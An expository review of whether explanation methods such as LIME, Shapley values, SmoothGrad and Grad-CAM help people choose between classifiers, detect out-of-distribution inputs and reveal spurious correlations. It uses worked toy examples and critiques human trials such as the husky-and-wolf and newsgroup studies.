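# Whether explanation methods help to choose between models, detect unfamiliar inputs and reveal spurious correlations

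## The three uses and what would count as help

Explanation methods report what a trained machine-learning model relied on, either for one prediction or for the model as a whole. Researchers often recommend them for three uses: choosing the best of several trained models, flagging inputs unlike the training data, and exposing a model that relies on a coincidence in its data. Simpler methods can also do each of these without explanations, so judging whether explanations help requires comparing them with those methods.

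Most of the models discussed here are classifiers. A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "flu" or "no flu" for a patient's record. Developers collect examples that people have labelled, called the training data, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until its outputs match most of the labels. A model can do well on the training data by memorising it, so developers hold back a second set of examples, the validation data, and compare candidate models by their accuracy on it. After choosing a model, they use a third set, the test data, to estimate its accuracy without the bias introduced by the selection.

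All three sets usually come from one collection, so any oddity in that collection appears in all of them. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, cites a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the label. A model that relied on the ID would score well in validation but could not use it to predict the label for a new patient.

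### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature (a word, a pixel, a table column) a number for its contribution to one prediction. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, when a model predicts flu, "sneeze" and "headache" count towards the prediction and "no fatigue" counts against it. A saliency map shows these numbers for an image as a heat map over the picture.

Concept-based explanations use concepts that a person would name, instead of raw features, to explain a model's output. For example, they can show how much the concept "stripes" matters to the label "zebra". *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes one such method, TCAV, which takes a direction in the model's internal activity that represents the concept and measures how fast the label's score rises along it.

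An example-based explanation shows the training items that most influenced a prediction, such as three old X-rays that influenced a diagnosis of pneumonia. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would change the prediction, for example that the applicant would have got the loan with £4,000 more income. Both definitions follow the taxonomy in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

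Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's internal parts directly. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a single neuron that makes a translation model write the masculine Spanish article *el* for "the doctor". The field also uses sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a model's activity into a long list of candidate concepts.

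*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, treats counterfactual and example-based explanations as answers to separate, complementary questions. A saliency map's failure at a task is therefore weak evidence that another kind of explanation, such as a list of influential training images, would also fail.

### The three jobs

Model selection means choosing which of several trained models to deploy. It is hard when validation accuracies are close, and harder when they are misleading. Lee and colleagues raise the general concern that two models can behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on a brittle rule of thumb. Accuracy can also be the wrong target. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a company might reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate recommender that puts little weight on clickbait, because clickbait may drive users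 away later.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature, such as the patient ID, and the label that holds in the training data but not in the task itself. It becomes a shortcut when a model learns to rely on it. A model may ignore a spurious correlation in its dataset, so finding one in the data does not show that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues cite an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Popular datasets for this task let a model guess many answers from one sentence alone, but models trained on both sentences did not necessarily answer that way.

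Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether a single input is unlike the training data. OOD generalisation is how well a model keeps working on data unlike its training data. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both with a driving model trained on sunny scenes. The model should still recognise a car in snow, which requires generalisation. If a deer walks into view and "deer" is not among the model's labels, the system should reject the input instead of forcing it into a known class, which requires detection. The car in snow is a covariate shift (the inputs look different, but the labels keep their meaning), and the deer is a semantic shift (a new class appears).

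Researchers disagree about which inputs count as out-of-distribution (OOD). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of detectors, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts a skin photograph with ink marks as OOD and holds that a detector should catch it, because such marks degrade the classifier's performance even though the diagnosis stays the same. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) offers a definition that covers both views: detection should find the inputs that a model cannot handle or that nobody wants it to handle. Under that definition, whether an input is OOD depends partly on the model.

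### Scoring a detector

A detector gives every input a score, here a higher one for a less familiar input, and a threshold turns the score into a flag. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate the two groups without fixing a threshold. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs as the positive group and read AUROC as the probability that an OOD input scores higher than an in-distribution one. If three OOD inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three in-distribution inputs score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the OOD input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs. The exception is the pair 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. Random guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. Swapping the positive group and reversing the scores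 does not change the AUROC.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, does fix a threshold, and its value depends on which group is treated as positive. Suppose a detector is tested on 100 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats the familiar images as positive. It sets the threshold so that 95 of them pass, then counts how many unfamiliar ones also pass. If 30 do, FPR95 is 30%. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the unfamiliar images as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95 of them, then count the false alarms among the familiar ones. The same detector might raise 40, which would make its FPR95 40%. Lower is better under both conventions, but the two figures measure different errors. A paper's use of the word "positive" does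 not always show which convention it follows. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, calls unfamiliar inputs positive but sets the FPR95 threshold so that 95% of the familiar ones pass.

Liang and colleagues tested a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, on pictures from another collection. The simplest detector, which flags an input when the classifier's highest class probability is low, missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar pictures. Their own method, ODIN, rescales the probabilities and changes the input slightly before scoring it, and it missed 4.3%. Neither method uses explanations, so both are baselines for judging a detector that does.

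*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many detectors of this kind respond to unusual internal features or unconfident predictions rather than to unfamiliarity itself. An input from a quite different source can produce neither. In a classifier for reddish skin lesions, Anthony and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data, had a 31.5% higher AUROC on red ink marks than on black ones, although black ink looks less like a lesion. Such blind spots leave explanations some room to improve on these simple baselines.

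### Two models and a tag

A toy example illustrates all three uses. A factory wants to sort parts by shape, and each part carries a coloured tag. Let s be +1 for a round part and −1 for a square one, and let t be +1 for a red tag and −1 for a blue one. In the training and validation data, every round part happens to have a red tag and every square part a blue one, so s and t are always equal. Model A computes 0.9s + 0.1t, and Model B computes 0.1s + 0.9t. A positive output means "round".

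For a linear model like these, a common attribution for a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives this formula. With equal numbers of round and square parts, both averages are zero, so the attribution is the weight times the value.

| Part | A: shape | A: tag | A: output | B: shape | B: tag | B: output |
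|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round, red tag | +0.9 | +0.1 | +1.0 | +0.1 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Square, blue tag | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Round, blue tag | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Square, red tag | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.1 | +0.9 | +0.8 |

Only the top two rows occur in validation. On those rows the models give identical outputs and both score 100%, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. The attributions show that B takes nine tenths of its output from the tag. This reveals B's shortcut, and anyone who knows that the factory wants to sort by shape can then choose A. A person has to supply that knowledge, because the same attributions would favour B if the factory wanted to sort by tag.

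The bottom two rows are parts whose tag disagrees with their shape. Model A gets them right, but model B doesn't. In both models, the two contributions have opposite signs for these parts. This never happens in validation, so a program could flag inputs with conflicting contributions as unfamiliar.

This alarm would be more complicated than necessary. All four weights are positive, so the contributions conflict exactly when s and t differ. One line of code that compares s with t would flag the same parts without an explanation or even a model. The size of the output would also work, since it is 1.0 for every part in validation and 0.8 for every part with the wrong tag. The other two jobs don't strictly need an attribution either. Swapping the red tag on a round part for a blue one leaves A's output at "round" but changes B's to "square".

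The attribution gets its information from that same swap. The formula above is a special case of the Shapley value, which is the average change in a model's expected output when a feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed. The version used for the table, which Chen and colleagues call interventional, fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones. For A and a round part, it pairs the shape equally often with red tags (output 1.0) and blue tags (output 0.8), which gives an average output of 0.9. The data contain no round parts with blue tags, so the method has to construct them to distinguish A from B.

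The toy case puts explanations at a disadvantage in one respect, because it has only two features and both are already named. A table with 1,000 columns has 499,500 pairs of columns to compare, and in a photograph the tag is a patch of pixels that nobody may have thought of as a feature. Explanations are most likely to help when they draw attention to something nobody suspected, so experiments that plant a shortcut without telling participants are more informative than those that warn them.

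### Beating a baseline

The toy case implies that an explanation counts as helping with a job only if people or programs do the job better with it than with the baseline, the simplest method that uses no explanation. If both work equally well, the baseline is preferable because it takes less effort.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) formalise much the same idea in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They first define a decision task by the possible actions, the unknown state of the world, and the payoff for each combination of action and state. For example, a doctor decides whether to take a biopsy without knowing whether the disease is present. The behavioural value of an explanation is the average payoff people achieve with it, minus the average payoff they achieve with the same inputs and prediction but no explanation.

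They also prove that a perfectly rational agent who already has the input and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from those two. An explanation can therefore only help people by giving them information they failed to extract themselves. This result is strong for decisions about single inputs to a fixed model but weaker for model selection. In the toy case, A and B give the same output for the same input but their attributions differ, so the attributions carry information that the validation results lack. A rational agent could still get that information by running the models with the tags swapped.

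Explanations have a discouraging record of helping people make decisions. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which supplied explanations, and it found that explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. Averages like this hide successes, and Guo and colleagues' own reanalysis of older experiments includes one. People who had to spot deceptive hotel reviews were 10 percentage points more accurate (95% interval 7 to 13) with a heat map over the words than without one. But whether an explanation counts as help can depend on the baseline. A heat map that highlighted words at random also raised accuracy, by 7 points (3 to 10). The real heat map's advantage over random highlights was only 3 points, and the intervals overlap, so much of the benefit may have come from having any words marked at all.

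### Three ways to fail

An explanation that does not beat its baseline may be unfaithful, meaning it does not match what the model computes. A second version of the Shapley value, the observational one, shows how this can happen even with exact arithmetic. It fills in unknown features with values that fit the known ones. In the factory data a round part always has a red tag, so once either feature is known, the expected output is 1.0 and the other feature adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives shape and tag 0.5 each for both A and B, so the explanation does not show how the models differ.

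Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health-survey data on 25,535 people. Their linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The observational version also gave credit to body mass index, which the model never received, because body mass index correlates with the features the model used. They defend this version for questions about the world, such as which genes drive a response to a drug, where a biologist wants credit shared among correlated features. It is unsuitable for debugging a model, so *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends the interventional version (there called "marginal") for finding out which of two correlated features a model depends on.

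People can also misread a faithful explanation or miss some of the information in it. A user who sees +0.9 next to the tag in model B might take the large number to mean that B is confident. Guo and colleagues found that a judge missed information when it used a list of the most important sparse-autoencoder features to decide whether a model had trained on toxic comments. Three features held nearly all the information needed, but the judge's accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five, well short of what was possible. The judge was a language model standing in for a person, so this is indirect evidence about human readers.

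Finally, an explanation can be faithful and well understood but irrelevant to the decision. If every part that the factory will ever see carries the matching tag, A and B will sort them all identically, so knowing that B relies on the tag changes nothing. Guo and colleagues give a real example, in which people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative. Most of the explanations added almost nothing to what participants could already tell from the text, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The sign-conflict alarm has the same weakness when it runs on model A. It goes off for every round part with a blue tag because the contributions do conflict, but the parts it sends to a human inspector are ones that A had already sorted correctly.

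## Choosing between two text classifiers with LIME

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on two of the three tasks, choosing between models and revealing a spurious correlation. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only a model's outputs, not its internals, so it can be used to explain any classifier and to compare quite different ones.

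### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME first describes the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise. In a document the parts are words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. A vector of ones and zeros, x′, records which parts are present. The classifier can take a less readable input, such as lists of numbers that stand for words, as long as LIME can convert each vector of ones and zeros into that form.

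The method then makes thousands of copies of the document, each keeping a random number of randomly chosen words, and runs the classifier f on each copy. Copies closer to the original get more weight, according to the formula πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where z is the copy, D is a measure of distance, and σ sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. LIME then fits a simple model g to the classifier's outputs on these copies. Ribeiro and colleagues used a linear model, which adds up one weight for each word still present, and these word weights are the explanation.

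The fit should match the classifier near the original document and be short enough to read. The objective combines the two aims:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

G is the family of simple models, L is the weighted error over all the copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ω is zero if the explanation uses at most K words and infinite otherwise. Checking every set of K words would take too long, so LIME picks the words with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. It then fits the weights of the chosen words by least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image classifier, took about ten minutes.

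A small example shows why LIME removes several words at once. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "atheism" whenever a post contains "Posting" or "Host", and 0 otherwise. If a post contains both, deleting either word alone changes nothing, so a method that deletes one word at a time would find no effect from either. Some of LIME's copies of the post lack both words, and for those the output drops to 0. If we ignore the other words and give the full post a weight of 1 and each copy that lacks one of the two words a weight of 0.5, the best linear fit assigns each word a coefficient of 0.6. The fit is only approximate, since the coefficients add up to 1.2 where the classifier outputs 1, but it identifies both words as relevant.

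Ribeiro and colleagues checked this kind of faithfulness on models simple enough to read directly. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any product review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A greedy method that deletes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes did much worse on the decision trees, where a single deletion often has no effect.

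LIME also has limits. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of present and absent patches cannot express that. If the classifier's behaviour is highly non-linear even close to the input, no short linear model will fit it, although the model's error on LIME's perturbed copies of the input gives some warning. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Contextual Local Explanation for Black Box Classifiers* that the word "not" can get a positive weight in one sentence and a negative weight in another, so anyone who applies the first explanation to the second sentence will go wrong.

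### Choosing which documents to show

A user who wants to judge a whole model can read only a few explanations. Submodular pick chooses them. It starts from a matrix W with one row per document and one column per word, where each entry is the absolute weight of that word in that document's explanation. The importance of word j is I_j = √(Σᵢ W_ij), so words that explain many predictions score higher. The coverage of a set of documents V is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of its explanations:

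c(V, W, I) = Σⱼ 1[some i in V has W_ij > 0] · I_j

The aim is to find the B documents with the highest coverage. In the invented matrix below, every weight is 1 or 0 and B is 2.

| Document | Posting | Host | Re | God | church | Coverage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.15 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
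| Importance | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |

The algorithm picks document 1 first because it has the highest coverage. Documents 2 and 3 would then add nothing, since the user has already seen all their words, so it picks document 4 next, although that document has the lowest coverage on its own. Documents 1 and 4 together cover everything, which a random pair would do only one time in six. Half the time, a random pair would show only header words.

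Finding the best set exactly is infeasible for large collections, but adding one document at a time in this way guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. The importance formula favours words that matter in many documents, which helps to find a widespread shortcut, but a cue that affects only a handful of predictions may be left out. Ribeiro and colleagues left a version for images to future work, because a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

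### A simulated user who knows which features are bad

Before recruiting people, Ribeiro and colleagues ran the model-selection task with a program in place of the user. A classifier had to sort 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews into positive and negative. The researchers added ten artificial features that were spuriously correlated with the class. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so a review containing it was twice as likely to belong to one class as to the other. In the test data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of both classes, so it did not help predict the class.

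They then trained pairs of random forests, each with 30 decision trees, until they found two whose validation accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5 points. The validation set held 320 reviews, a fifth of the 1,600 training reviews, so each review accounted for about 0.3 points of accuracy. Two models within 0.1 points of each other must therefore have classified the same number of reviews correctly, and validation accuracy could not distinguish between them.

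The simulated user looked at the explanations of B validation reviews and marked every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy. It then counted how many validation predictions it should distrust because of the marked features, and chose the forest with fewer such predictions. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick chose the better forest more often than any other method. Its lead over LIME with randomly picked reviews was largest when the user saw only a few reviews. LIME beat the greedy method whichever way the reviews were picked. Parzen, a gradient-based method, did only slightly better than guessing.

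All of these competitors are explanation methods, so the test doesn't compare any of them with a check that uses no explanations. Anyone who can recognise the ten bad features can run such a check by deleting them from the validation reviews, running both forests again and seeing which one changes more of its predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues used this procedure to define the right answers in a companion test about trust in single predictions. They labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if it changed when those features were removed. LIME's F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false alarms, ranged from 91.8 to 96.7 out of 100. Deleting the features and rerunning the model would have scored 100, because the right answers were defined that way.

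The rules of that companion test also favoured LIME over the greedy method, which scored between 45.0 and 58.1. With LIME, the simulated user subtracted the weights of the untrusted words and distrusted the prediction only if this flipped the result. The greedy method supplies no weights, so the simulated user distrusted every prediction whose explanation contained an untrusted word, however small the word's effect. This cruder rule explains some of the gap between the two methods. Parzen, which does supply weights, scored between 81.7 and 94.3.

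The deletion check needs a complete list of the bad features, which nobody has in practice. Explanations could help by revealing features that nobody had listed. The simulated user imitates this by marking only the features it has been shown, but it recognises the bad ones without error. A human trial would be needed to test whether people can do as well.

Zhang and colleagues later reused the 2016 protocol, with the same ten features and thresholds, to test a variant of LIME that also gives weights to pairs of words, such as "not" together with "bad". LIME and the variant chose the better forest about equally often. The variant was slightly ahead when the user saw few reviews and LIME when the user saw many. The greedy method did worse, and random explanations led to the right choice about 50% of the time. These results give some support to the original finding, though less than a fully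 independent replication would. In the companion test on single predictions, Zhang and colleagues report the same sixteen scores for the random and greedy methods, in the same order, as the 2016 paper, even though two of the four columns now stand for different kinds of model. They probably reused those scores instead of running the methods again.

### People choosing between two newsgroup classifiers

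For the human trial, Ribeiro and colleagues used 20 newsgroups, a standard collection of posts from internet discussion groups. The task was to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The collection contains strong spurious correlations. The word "Posting", from the message headers, occurs in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which are in the atheism class. The names of frequent posters are also spuriously correlated with the class.

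They trained one support vector machine, a common type of classifier, on the original posts and another on a cleaned version with many of these features removed. To test both outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages about each of the two subjects.

| Training data | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

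Guessing would get 50% of the web pages right, so the classifier with 94.0% test accuracy had learned very little about religion. Anyone who chose by test accuracy would have deployed it. The cleaned classifier still got nearly a third of the web pages wrong, but it was clearly the better choice.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each participant saw six documents, with the two classifiers' explanations side by side and at most six words in each explanation. They then said which classifier would do better in the real world. The explanations came from either LIME or the greedy method, and the documents came from either submodular pick or a random draw, which made four conditions with 100 participants in each.

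Participants were good at finding the better classifier in all four conditions. They chose much better when submodular pick selected the documents than when the documents were drawn at random, and LIME beat the greedy method in both cases. Most participants said that one classifier clearly used more meaningful words. A few got confused and chose for arbitrary reasons.

This is a success for explanations, because lay people who read six short lists of words avoided an error that the standard procedure would have led an expert to make. The error is realistic, since Ribeiro and colleagues note that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would not generalise. They also cite an earlier experiment by Groce and colleagues, whose participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data without noticing what was wrong with the collection.

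The trial had no group without explanations, however, so it can't show how much difference the explanations made. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review that covers many human trials of this kind, urge researchers to report their control conditions in more detail. They also describe an experiment on predicted apartment prices, with 1,250 Mechanical Turk workers, that included a baseline with no model. Presenting more of the data made people worse at noticing odd apartments and correcting the model's errors, a kind of harm that the newsgroup trial could not have detected.

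The lack of a no-explanation group may matter less here than it seems. Someone who sees only six documents and two sets of predicted labels has almost no basis for choosing between the classifiers, and would probably do little better than chance. Later trials of model selection did include a no-explanation group, but the images and predictions in those trials gave people more information to use.

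Testing both classifiers on new data, as Ribeiro and colleagues did to establish the right answer, is a stronger alternative to explanations. They used 1,638 web pages, but fewer would do. If the two classifiers make their errors independently, a rough calculation from the accuracies above suggests that 50 labelled pages would identify the better one about 89% of the time, and 100 pages about 96%. Someone would have to think of looking outside the newsgroups and then collect and label the pages, neither of which is needed to use six explanations. Where labelled examples from the place of deployment are easy to get, though, a small new test set is the right baseline for judging explanations, and the trial did not include that comparison.

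The greedy method does little more than delete words and check how the prediction changes, yet with randomly drawn documents it still let most users choose the better classifier. Much of the benefit seems to come from simply seeing some influential words, with LIME's weighting and fitting adding more.

It is harder to judge how far the result carries over to other models, because all 400 participants compared the same two classifiers. Having many participants makes the estimate more precise for this pair but provides no evidence about others. The pair was also easy to judge by reading. Ribeiro and colleagues had made the better classifier by removing words that looked irrelevant to them, and participants had to notice which classifier still used such words. A harder test would have compared two models that both rely on plausible words, one of them wrongly.

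Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether lay people could repair the worse classifier. Ten participants each saw ten of its explanations, with ten words in each, and crossed out the words that they thought should not count. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each participant, showed each new version to five more people, and repeated this once more, which produced 250 classifiers in the last round. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although none of the participants knew that those pages existed. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Submodular pick again helped, as participants removed about 200 words along each path with it, compared with 157 when documents were drawn at random. Here too, a group without explanations would have been informative. It could have crossed out words on a plain list of those most strongly correlated with the label, where "Posting" would have been near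 the top.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The third human trial tested whether people would notice that a classifier relied on a spurious correlation. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like.

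The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. The classifier was right about eight, but it called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches that had counted towards each prediction, and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

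| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the change in the second row. Only two students failed to name snow at the end, so at most two had stopped naming it, and if two had, fifteen others had started. The first row is less certain. Seven students may have lost their trust while nobody gained any, but the totals would be the same if ten had lost it and three had gained it.

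The lack of a control group is a bigger problem than the sample size. Every student answered the questions twice about the same ten pictures, and by the second time they had already thought about how the classifier might work. Being asked again can also suggest that the first answer missed something. A second group that looked at the pictures again without LIME would have shown how much of the change came from LIME. The 12 students who mentioned snow before seeing any explanation had worked it out from only the pictures and the two errors, though they all guessed at other cues too.

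The fall in trust is also ambiguous because the trial included no good classifier. The students may have learned to tell bad models from good ones, or the heat maps may have made them more suspicious of any model. If a good classifier had lost as much trust, the explanations would not have helped the students decide which classifier to deploy.

Sorting the 60 further pictures by predicted label would have been a simpler check. The classifier's predictions matched the presence of snow, so the snowy scenes would have ended up in one group and the rest in the other, and most people would have seen the pattern quickly. However, the explanations let students find it with ten pictures instead of 60, and a subtler fault might not separate the pictures so clearly.

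Both human trials are limited by their use of obvious cues. Anyone who sees the snow behind a wolf or the word "Posting" in a message about atheism highlighted knows at once that it shouldn't decide the answer. A hospital's scanner might give its images a slightly different contrast, and a heat map over the lungs would look sensible even if the contrast had decided the diagnosis. LIME would have particular trouble there because contrast, like the sepia tone, belongs to the whole picture and not to any patch. The students were also asked directly how the classifier told the animals apart, which prompted them to look for a cue, whereas a later blinded study of 200 people did not tell its participants that there was a shortcut to find.

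## Choosing between two image classifiers with saliency maps

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) reports a trial in which people with some machine-learning experience compared two image classifiers on photographs, with or without saliency maps. Unlike the 2016 newsgroup trial, it included a group that chose without explanations. None of the maps significantly improved people's answers, not even an artificial one that Im and colleagues had designed to reveal the correct answer.

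### SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

Two of the three maps in the trial came from real explanation methods. Both methods use gradients. An image classifier computes a score S_c(x) for each class c and picks the class with the highest score. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of that score, M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Such maps tend to look like scattered specks. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that a pixel's gradient can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Their method therefore averages the map over n copies of the image with random noise added:

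M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + N(0, σ²))

Here σ sets the strength of the noise. If a pixel's gradient is 5, −4, 6 and −3 on four noisy copies, SmoothGrad gives it the average, 1. Smilkov and colleagues got good results with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object, because nobody knows what the correct map for a network looks like. This is a drawback for model selection, because a method preferred for its sensible-looking maps might make a bad model look sensible too.

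Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. That layer holds a set of coarse grids, called feature maps, and each grid A^k records where in the image some pattern appears. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the class score y^c over the Z cells of each grid, which gives the grid a weight. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero (the ReLU function):

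α_k^c = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij

L^c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k)

Suppose one grid responds to wheels and has a weight of 2 for "bus", and another responds to fur and has a weight of −1. A cell with a wheel value of 1 and a fur value of 0.5 gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. A cell with no wheel and a fur value of 1 gets −1, which is raised to 0. The networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used had grids of 14 by 14 cells, so the map shows a blurry region rather than an outline.

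### A bus detector and a car detector

Both classifiers in the trial were supposed to detect buses and trains. Im and colleagues made them by retraining the same ready-made network, ResNet-18, on two sets of 3,400 everyday photographs. In the first set, half the photographs showed a bus or a train and the rest showed neither. In the second, the photographs labelled as positive showed cars, vans or trucks and the rest showed no vehicles, so the second model learned to detect the wrong vehicles. Im and colleagues chose such an extreme error because they reasoned that maps that fail to help here would be unlikely to help with subtler differences.

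Participants studied 32 example photographs with each model's prediction and confidence. Half of the photographs showed a bus or train, and a quarter showed cars. Participants then answered 15 questions. In twelve, they saw a new photograph and judged which model was more likely to classify it correctly. In the other three, they chose which model a company should deploy at a station, depending on whether the company cared more about false alarms or missed vehicles.

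One group saw no maps. The other six saw SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or the artificial "oracle" maps, either with the 32 examples only or with both the examples and the test questions. Im and colleagues included the examples-only groups because a map next to a test question can reveal the model's prediction without helping anyone understand the model. They recruited 43 people and excluded one who misunderstood the directions, which left five to seven in each group.

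| Maps | People | Accuracy | p-value against no maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 67.8% | |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 5 | 80.0% | 0.074 |
| SmoothGrad throughout | 6 | 48.9% | 0.010 |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 7 | 68.6% | 0.906 |
| Grad-CAM throughout | 6 | 66.7% | 0.875 |
| Oracle, examples only | 6 | 72.2% | 0.518 |
| Oracle throughout | 6 | 75.6% | 0.249 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the maps had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant below 0.05, but six independent comparisons at that level would have about a one in four chance of at least one false alarm. Im and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, dividing 0.05 by six, and required a p-value below 0.0083. No comparison met this threshold. The comparison that came closest showed a harmful effect, with people who saw SmoothGrad maps throughout doing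 no better than guessing.

People who saw the same maps only with the examples had the best score in the trial. One possible reason is that people who had a map next to every question stopped comparing photographs. Of the 18 people who saw maps only with the examples, seven mentioned looking for similar examples, compared with one of the 18 who saw maps throughout. The SmoothGrad maps were also hard to read. Two participants disagreed about whether Model B marked more or fewer pixels as important than Model A. One participant took many marked pixels as a sign that a model was confused, and another took them as a sign that it would miss fewer trains. Each group had only five or six people, so some of the difference in scores could be due to which people were in each group.

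Each accuracy has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way, and the interval for a difference between two groups is wider. Calculated from the published figures, the interval for the effect of oracle maps shown throughout runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 21, and the interval for Grad-CAM shown throughout runs from a loss of 15 to a gain of 13. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit from Grad-CAM unlikely but does not rule out one of 10 points, which would matter to a developer. To have an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold, a map would have had to raise accuracy by about 21 points, to nearly 89%.

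Even these ranges are probably too narrow. The published intervals match a calculation that treats 15 answers from each of six people as 90 independent observations. Someone who misreads the maps is likely to get several questions wrong for the same reason, so the answers provide less information than 90 independent ones would. This weakens the evidence both that SmoothGrad did harm and that the other maps did nothing.

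### Why the oracle maps did not help more

The oracle maps followed simple rules. If a model predicted a bus or train, its map highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular region if the photograph had no vehicle. If it predicted neither, its map highlighted some other object. When both models made the same prediction, both maps highlighted the same object, more brightly for the more confident model. The difference between the two maps always indicated the right answer.

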